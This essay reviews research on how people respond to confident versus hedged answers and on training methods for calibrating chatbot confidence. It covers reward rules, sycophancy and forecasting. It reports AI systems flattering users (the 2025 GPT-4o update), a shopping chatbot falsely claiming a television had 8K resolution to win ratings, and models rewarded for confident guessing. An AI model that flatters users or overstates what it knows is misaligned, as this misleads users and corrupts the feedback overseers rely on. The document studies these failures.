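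The index only partly measures calibration. A right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore make many reasonable guesses that turn out wrong, and adding "I'm 60% sure" wouldn't improve its score. A very low rate of wrong answers doesn't prove good calibration either. In one set of results from 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

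Recent models still have trouble expressing degrees of doubt in words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by checking how many of the model's other answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase, treating unhedged sentences as a separate category.

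Average confidence differed little from phrase to phrase. The standard deviation of these averages was about 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though confidence in single sentences ranged widely. So a reader may learn little from "probably" and "perhaps" about which answer the model would repeat more consistently. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one task to another, but for several models the order was much less similar when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Those models separated hedged from unhedged sentences more reliably than one hedge from another.

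A chatbot could have a well-calibrated estimate of 70% for the battery and still choose the wrong words for it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models described each prediction with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and chose another phrase for its uncertainty. They usually gave the same description to the same prediction, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the key figures directly didn't solve the problem.

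## Does repeated interaction correct the preference?

People who distrust one-shot ratings often hope that users who keep meeting the same answerer will learn to discount empty confidence.

Repeated interaction should expose overconfidence quickly if users always learn whether an answer was right. Suppose a chatbot always says "definitely" and is right 70% of the time. The chance that a user has seen at least one error is then 66% after three answers and 97% after ten. If the user learns the truth about only one answer in five, the chance after ten answers falls to 46%. If the chatbot still says "definitely" but is right 95% of the time, a user who checks all ten answers has a 40% chance of seeing an error.

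For repeated interaction to correct the preference, users must notice an error, connect it with the chatbot's wording, and still make good use of the right answers.

### Fifty rounds with the same assistant

Zhou and colleagues tested this by turning their capital-city questions into a 50-round game. Players now saw the whole answer from an AI assistant called Marvin, with a strengthener or a weakener in its wording. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, then learned how their choice had turned out. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin, or never did, would finish with zero, and players had to use the wording to do better.

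Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of three versions of the experiment. In the calibrated version, strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones. The overconfident version added five wrong answers with strengtheners to the first 20 rounds, and the underconfident version added five right answers with weakeners. The last 30 rounds were calibrated in every version.

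| Version | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 97% over the whole game | 97% over the whole game |
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Players of the calibrated version had little to learn. In the early rounds, they already relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with weakeners. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and nearly 1%.

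In the overconfident version, players relied on 81% of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds, but only 66% of those answers were right. This was sensible under the game's scoring, though Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. Relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right gains about 0.3 points on average and looking it up gains nothing, so a player who understood the odds would have relied on every confident answer.

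Overconfident answers continued to harm players' decisions after Marvin's tone began to match its accuracy. Players who had seen them still made a poor decision in about four of the last 30 rounds, compared with fewer than one for players in the underconfident version. They also relied on 9% of the answers with weakeners, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% among players who had not seen overconfident answers. Confident errors therefore seem to have made Marvin's expressions of doubt less useful as well.

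Underconfidence did more harm than overconfidence while it lasted, but players recovered from it completely. The scoring may partly explain this, because a confident error lost the player a point, while a needless hedge only meant missing a chance to gain one. Players might have resented the hedges more if looking up an answer had taken an hour.

The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This could also have removed the players most confused by the confident errors, which would make the damage look smaller than it was. The game recorded players' decisions, not their ratings, so it doesn't show whether they came to like a confident Marvin less.

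### How long distrust lasts

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, with confidence given in percentages instead of words. Participants saw 60 questions with made-up premises, so they couldn't know or look up the answers. For each question, a simulated AI system gave an answer and a confidence level. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result.

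One group saw only ordinary answers. Another saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. After the errors, the second group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. The researchers also compared each person's bets before and after the errors and found a drop of 1.4 cents.

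They also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows what happened afterwards.

| Confident errors | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

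A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five confident errors, participants eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. Wins and losses were equal in size, so anyone who is right 90% of the time should bet the full 10 cents, and betting less cost the participants money.

Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other.

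Another group saw five right answers given with confidence between 10% and 40%. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but their earnings fell almost as much. They earned 4.2 cents per round, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for people who saw neither problem. Confident errors therefore do not always cost the user much more than underconfidence does, although underconfidence did no lasting damage in Zhou and colleagues' game.

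The ordinary answers were not strictly calibrated. Right answers had confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right until the confident errors began. A well-calibrated system would give some wrong answers at 80% confidence from the start, so a few more might shock users less.

The experiment took participants 6.7 minutes on average, so the "lasting" distrust it found lasted a few minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken it. But *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of a different kind of task. People who saw the outcomes generally came to trust an accurate system more, but their trust dropped after they followed advice that was worse than their own judgement, and they then performed worse.

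When users interact with an answerer repeatedly and learn whether its answers were right, confident errors damage its reputation. This correction is crude, because users also become warier of trustworthy answers.

### Witnesses whose mistakes come out

Psychologists had already found that people judge confident speakers harshly once an error is exposed. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The main witness was either absolutely sure or admittedly unsure, and either right or wrong about when a thief had left a room.

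Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, and less credible when there was one. An uncertain witness who had made a mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who hadn't. But with only about 12 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between these two witnesses.

In another experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. Participants initially believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants must have used them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence.

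MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded more generally from two later experiments with opposing witnesses that people start by assuming confidence is a sign of being right. Once people can compare a witness's confidence with the facts, they give more credit to witnesses who were justified in believing what they said. By this standard, a mechanic who wrongly says "probably the battery" has an excuse that one who said "definitely" lacks.

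Every participant in these experiments was told about the mistake. A user who never checks an answer, or forgets how the chatbot worded it, wouldn't compare the wording with whether the answer was correct.

### Free, missing and costly information about accuracy

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could learn whether an adviser was right. Participants, who could win prizes for accuracy, estimated people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. Confident advisers were about 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30%. Each adviser was either right or wrong on all five photographs in a row, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

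At the end, participants rated their adviser from 1 to 5 on qualities such as competence and reliability. The table shows the average ratings from people who had learned, after each photograph, whether the adviser was right. The first study had 184 participants, and this part of the second had 120.

| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Always right, unconfident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
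| Always wrong, unconfident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Always wrong, confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy affected people's ratings of advisers the most. Confidence slightly helped accurate advisers, though this effect was not significant in the second study, and it clearly hurt inaccurate ones. This is close to a direct test of whether repeated interaction corrects the preference, because people rated the adviser after several meetings with known outcomes.

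Another 131 people in the second study had the same five meetings but never learned whether the adviser was right. They still preferred confident advisers, rating them 3.54 compared with 3.20 for unconfident ones, and their ratings didn't depend on the adviser's accuracy. They also moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, but only 60% towards an unconfident one's.

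For the remaining 126 people, information about the adviser's accuracy cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and a perfect estimate earned only two. They bought it 22% of the time, averaging 0.63 purchases out of five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 when the adviser was unconfident. The adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to buy the information that could have shown it was unjustified.

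In this group, people moved their estimates 77% of the way toward those of confident advisers, compared with 54% for other advisers, though they did not rate the two kinds of adviser significantly differently. Among people who never bought the information, the figures were 83% and 42%, while among those who did, the adviser's confidence made almost no difference to influence. People chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the task.

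This difference in checking could delay correction. Suppose a confident adviser and an unconfident one are each wrong 30% of the time, and a client keeps checking them at the rates in Sah and colleagues' study. On average, the client would first catch the unconfident adviser in an error after about 11 meetings, and the confident adviser after about 26.

Milder exaggeration would be even harder to detect than 95% confidence from an adviser who is always wrong. Suppose one mechanic is right 90% of the time and another is right 70% of the time, but both say they are 90% sure. After ten checked diagnoses, the accurate mechanic has a 93% chance of making at most two mistakes. The overconfident mechanic has a 38% chance of doing as well, so many customers would see nothing wrong.

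### Advisers who compete for clients

In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), advisers were more overconfident when clients could choose among them. The advisers tried to sell their advice, either in competition with other sellers or to a single client with whom the researchers had paired them. They were overconfident in both situations, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition increased overconfidence even in an experiment where some advisers were better than others.

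Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* quotes a *New Scientist* account of one such experiment by Moore, again with weights and photographs. In each of eight rounds, people bought advice from one of four volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each volunteer was, but not the estimate. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving more and more precise answers. This escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or refuse one person's advice.

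In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but confidence influenced them more than past errors did, so they still rewarded overconfidence. This seems to conflict with Sah and colleagues' results, where accuracy mattered more than confidence whenever people knew how accurate the adviser had been. One likely reason for the difference is that Sah and colleagues' participants judged a single adviser with a perfect or very poor record, while these buyers had to compare four advisers who were each sometimes wrong.

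Buyers also had to choose before seeing any advice, which is more like choosing which chatbot to open than comparing two answers. If users can easily switch, a company whose chatbot expresses doubt risks losing some of them, including some who remember past mistakes, to a rival whose chatbot sounds more confident.

### Do AI persuaders lose their advantage?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which found that AI persuaders hedged less than human ones, also measured how people's responses changed over time. Each quiz-taker answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a single persuader, who argued for the wrong answer on about half of them. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them.

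Over the whole quiz, people chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which implies a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders' success hardly changed from the first question to the last. A second model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders and had lost its lead by the end, but this comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier study.

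People mainly became less willing to accept wrong answers from the models. For Claude, agreement fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for the right one. This correction is more useful than the general distrust in the betting game, because people continued to accept good advice.

They could apparently make this correction from their own knowledge. After someone had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while the persuader argued against it, agreement with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the two figures were almost equal. Knowledgeable people are more likely to have such experiences and may also be harder to persuade, but that should have produced a similar gap with human persuaders.

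People may also have grown tired of the models' style. Another language model counted an average of 5.3 repeated rhetorical features in Claude's chats and 3.1 in the human persuaders'. Either way, a persuader that argues for the wrong answer half the time gives people far more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary chatbot does.

The role of confident wording is less clear. People agreed more often with persuaders that used more words such as "completely" and "totally", but the amount of hedging didn't predict agreement. This differs from the preference data, in which raters seemed to punish doubt more than they rewarded certainty. Claude's greater use of these confident words could account for about a fifth of its lead. But the researchers didn't assign the words at random, and DeepSeek used them more than Claude while persuading fewer people.

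### When users come back but never check

Quiz-takers could draw on what they already knew, but people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. If they never find out whether its answers were right, repeated use may strengthen a mistaken view of the chatbot.

Suppose every car fault has two possible causes, and a driver's first guess is right 60% of the time. One chatbot always agrees with the driver, so it is also right 60% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time, whatever the driver thinks, so it agrees with the driver only 56% of the time. A driver who judges the chatbots by agreement will think the first is never wrong and the second is wrong in about 22 of 50 conversations. The driver has much more evidence after 50 conversations than after one, but it favours the worse chatbot.

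A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how this could affect training. The update, which OpenAI released in late April, flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists other effects, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing its release.

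The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations increased sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory does so generally. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report training the same model without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

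Even when people who use ChatGPT every day give an answer a thumbs-up, they usually do it just after reading the answer, before they could know whether following it was a good idea.

Other tests failed in a similar way. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the full release, partly through user feedback, so feedback from the wider public was still useful once people looked at what users were complaining about.

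OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account of the episode, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help where people discover that they have been misled or grow tired of flattery, but much less where they never find out, like the driver who counts agreement as accuracy. People who do find out may stop using the chatbot, and developers who measure satisfaction only among the remaining users will then miss the most informative complaints.

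Sycophancy is also different from confidence. A sycophantic chatbot might agree hesitantly with a hesitant user, so the episode isn't evidence that long-term users reward certainty. But it shows that a developer can collect ratings from regular users on a huge scale and still reward answers that please them when they give the rating.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers can also reward a reply for its likely effect on the rest of the conversation. CollabLLM, a 2025 training method, uses a language model to play the user and continue the conversation several times after the reply. The reply's reward is the average score of the finished conversations. Each score combines success at the user's task, a penalty for length, and another model's judgement of how well the chatbot engaged with the user.

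This changes the value of a reply that seems unhelpful by itself. Suppose "It's the battery" is right 70% of the time. If the chatbot instead asks, "Do the headlights dim when you turn the key?", the driver's reply raises the accuracy of its diagnosis to 85%. A one-shot rater, who sees only the diagnosis and the question, may well prefer the diagnosis. But if a correct diagnosis scores 1 point and an extra exchange subtracts 0.05, asking the question scores 0.80 on average and diagnosing immediately scores 0.70.

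The benefit comes from scoring performance on the task. If the final score measured only the simulated user's satisfaction, the chatbot could score well by being friendly and giving a confident diagnosis, just as it could after a single reply, and it would have more turns in which to please the user.

Even a chatbot trained on task success might not learn to say "probably". "It's the battery" and "It's probably the battery" name the same part, so they earn the same reward if the score depends only on the diagnosis. The hedge helps when it changes what the driver does, for example by leading them to get a cheap battery test before buying a new battery. For training to reward the hedge, the simulated driver would have to react to it as a real one would, and the score would have to include the money saved.

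## Feedback from scored outcomes

A developer who knows which diagnosis was right still has to decide how many points each answer earns. Some scoring rules give a model the best expected score when it reports its actual uncertainty, while others reward unjustified certainty even though they grade answers against the correct diagnosis.

### Scoring a stated probability

Let q be the probability an answerer gives to the battery being at fault. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between q and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if it was the battery and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. If the battery is at fault in 70% of such cases, the expected score is

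0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the car, which no choice of q can remove. The second term penalizes any q other than 0.7, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

The absolute gap between forecast and truth looks like an equally sensible measure, but it has a different effect.

| Statement | Expected squared gap (Brier) | Expected absolute gap |
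|---|---|---|
| 70% battery | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Certainly the battery | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Certainly the starter motor | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If a chatbot is scored on the absolute gap between its stated probability and the outcome, its best policy is to claim certainty about the likelier part. A developer who knew the truth about every car could therefore still train the chatbot to say "definitely" when it is unsure.

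The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper but penalizes near-certainty much more heavily. Saying 99% when the real chance is 70% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, while the expected logarithmic loss more than doubles, from 0.61 to 1.39. Neither rule is proper if the prize goes to whoever scores best, as in the forecasting contests.

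### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the battery is the right answer 70% of the time, "definitely the battery" and "probably the battery" both earn 0.7 points on average, so the hedge gets no credit, and "I don't know" earns nothing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models confidently state falsehoods. The paper proves that declining to answer is never the best response under such grading, whatever the answerer believes. In one example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

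Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which a language model grades against a rubric, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing falsehoods. They doubt that more tests for hallucination will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

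p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than k / (1 + k). A penalty of t / (1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. That penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, naming the battery earns 0.4 points on average. With a penalty of 3, it loses 0.2, so the answerer should decline.

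Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that one model can do well at every threshold. This would discourage wild guesses, but it wouldn't teach a chatbot to say "probably". At a threshold of 50%, "probably" and "definitely" still get the same score. At 75%, an answerer that has good reason to suspect the battery but is less than 75% sure tells the driver "I don't know".

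Developers can also reward abstention in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives an admission of uncertainty the same full point as a right answer. A model that maximized only this reward would decline every question unless it was certain, but the trained model, Qwen3-8B, declined 55% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22% to 40% on the factual set and from 49% to 61% on the science set, though it gave slightly fewer right answers overall. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can also cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

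### Ratings given after the outcome

People can also use outcomes without a formula, by rating advice after they have seen its results. *RLHS* tests this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot sees the prices and eight features of three options, with some features listed as unspecified. The customer needs one particular feature and has to ask the chatbot about it.

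A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and provided the training ratings. It compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the one with better service, either immediately or after receiving a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase had the required feature. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

A separate score measured the customer's real benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two models had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and the second 0.77. A third cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said the third one had 8K resolution, and the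 customer bought it. The chatbot trained on later ratings recommended the $1,438 television.

The table gives the final results for the shopping chatbot, a Llama-2-7B model, under two training methods. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Ratings | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on preference pairs | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
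| Direct training on preference pairs | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while real benefit fell. The same happened with restaurants and courses. An immediate rater has to predict how a purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can sway that prediction by overstating what it knows. Once the customer has the television, they can see its resolution for themselves, whatever the chatbot claimed. Simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate to help. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, PPO still raised real benefit to 0.12.

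The researchers then tested two Llama-3-8B shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
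|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed that one chatbot was much worse for its customers. The differences in the other rows are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance. Ten people judged each chatbot in each scenario, so the results are more certain for those replies than for shopping chatbots in general.

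Each person used only one chatbot in one scenario, so they couldn't learn its reliability through repeated use. The improvement therefore came from knowing the outcome. It also depended on using a language model's ratings in place of people's during training. In a separate check, the language model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, though, a judge that agreed with majorities just 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all of them.

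Seeing an outcome doesn't reveal everything wrong with the advice. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on later ratings said only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. A customer who learned that the $950 model's racks were adjustable would have no reason to complain.

People's ratings after an outcome don't necessarily form a proper scoring rule either. In the first weight-guessing study by Sah and colleagues, confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating by 0.33 points and lowered an inaccurate one's by 0.61. If people rated single answers that way, sounding confident would raise an adviser's expected rating whenever the chance of being right exceeded 0.61 / (0.33 + 0.61), or 65%. The second study's ratings imply a threshold of 81%. Those advisers said they were about 95% sure when confident and 30% sure when not.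 If they could choose only between those two statements, the Brier score would favour the confident one when the chance of being right exceeded 62.5%. People who know the outcome may therefore punish unjustified confidence at least as strongly as the Brier score does, although these participants had seen five right or five wrong estimates in a row.

### Training models to state their chances

A model that answers questions chooses both what to say and how confident to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both choices by combining right-or-wrong grading with the Brier score:

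reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence in its answer. The table gives the expected rewards for the faulty car.

| Answer and confidence | Right-or-wrong part | Brier part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Battery, 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Starter motor, 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
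| Windscreen wipers, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier part alone, the model would do best by giving a diagnosis it knows is wrong, such as faulty wipers, and stating zero confidence in it. Adding the right-or-wrong part removes that incentive. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected total reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its actual probability of being right.

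Some proper scoring rules don't work in this combination. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier part, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, on average. Blaming the wipers with 0% confidence would score zero, so a model would sometimes do better by deliberately giving an absurd answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so doubt was often justified. They trained separate models on mathematics. Each entry below gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

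| Test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 40%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.37 | 62%, 0.03 |
| Six other question sets | 53%, 0.40 | 54%, 0.46 | 56%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 56%, 0.39 | 73%, 0.26 | 73%, 0.10 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the other model wasn't trained to state its confidence. But when that model was first asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so a better prompt can't replace the training. The combined-reward model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar kinds of questions is still poor, and Damani and colleagues found that it could be highly confident in answers that contradicted each other.

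*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of deliberately wrong answers by training only the model's stated confidence. The model answers first, then rates its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and training with the logarithmic score changes only that rating. On trivia questions, this lowered a Llama-3-8B model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.02 while accuracy stayed at 63%.

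The stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with the AUC rising from 0.59 to 0.86. PPO-M and PPO-C, the repairs that don't need the right answers, had AUCs below 0.55 and ECEs above 0.32 in the same test. This suggests that scoring confidence against the truth teaches a model something that adjusting a reward model doesn't.

The benefit carried over to some new subjects better than others. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On everyday knowledge, it stayed near 0.29, although AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

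Two papers extend these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give several answers with a probability for each. Such a model could give the driver the answer "battery 70%, starter motor 30%", which keeps the outlier diagnosis and weights it by its likelihood.

### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting questions provide outcomes on a large scale because events eventually settle them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and on 100,000 automatically generated ones. The reward was the negative Brier score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B with five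 proper scoring rules.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 study, 1,265 questions** | | |
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| **2026 study, 965 questions** | | |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
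| Trained with the logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Trained with a rule that emphasises forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The two studies used different questions, so their scores aren't comparable. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. In the 2026 study, 28.5% of the test events happened, so always saying 28.5% would score 0.204.

All five scoring rules in the 2026 study are proper, meaning that in theory a model gets its best expected score by reporting its honest probabilities. The models trained on the same questions and outcomes, but their calibration differed considerably. This can happen because the rules differ in how much they reward a model for correcting its errors during training. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the small differences may be due to chance.

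*AlphaBet* (2026) separates two ways to improve at forecasting. A model can find more relevant information, or it can turn the information it has into a more accurate probability. In the car example, an answerer who says "definitely the battery" without asking anything has an expected Brier score of 0.30. If asking about the headlights would allow an honest diagnosis with an 85% chance of being right, the expected score would be 0.13. Failing to ask accounts for 0.08 of the difference, and exaggerating accounts for 0.09.

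*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions to search for evidence and make forecasts. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it made better forecasts than every leading model in the test, including Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025.

The benefits may extend beyond forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from the news also reduced its hallucinations on a test of ordinary facts.

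### How a training method can undo a proper rule

The training method can reintroduce the incentive that a proper scoring rule removes. GRPO, a popular method, has a model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose half the answers in a group say there is a 70% chance that the battery is at fault and half say 100%. If the battery is at fault, the bolder answers get the better Brier score by 0.09. If it isn't, they do worse by 0.51. The battery is at fault 70% of the time, so the bolder answers do worse on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, with the better half at +1 and the worse half at −1. The bolder answers then average 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours them. This recreates the contest in which the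 closest forecast wins and the margin doesn't matter.

In an experiment with artificial data, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Accuracy was 75% either way. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues found that 39% of forecasts from the model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, including some at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%, though that model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

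### Missing, noisy and late outcomes

Many questions never get a clear outcome. The 2026 comparison of scoring rules used only yes-or-no questions that events settled unambiguously within 7 to 90 days. No such test exists for a good wedding speech or for whether someone should have changed careers. Even for practical advice, an outcome may reveal only part of the truth. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of sending a message to one department. The outcome shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been. Similarly, if a driver replaces the battery and the car still won't start, that doesn't prove the starter motor is at fault.

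Developers will therefore probably keep using ratings alongside outcomes, and the ratings can distort a proper score. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score plus a bonus from a reward model that likes confidence, and the bonus rises steadily from 0 at 0% confidence to b at 100%. The best statement is then

q = p + b / 2

up to a maximum of 100%. With a bonus of only 0.2, a chatbot that believes 70% does best by saying 80%.

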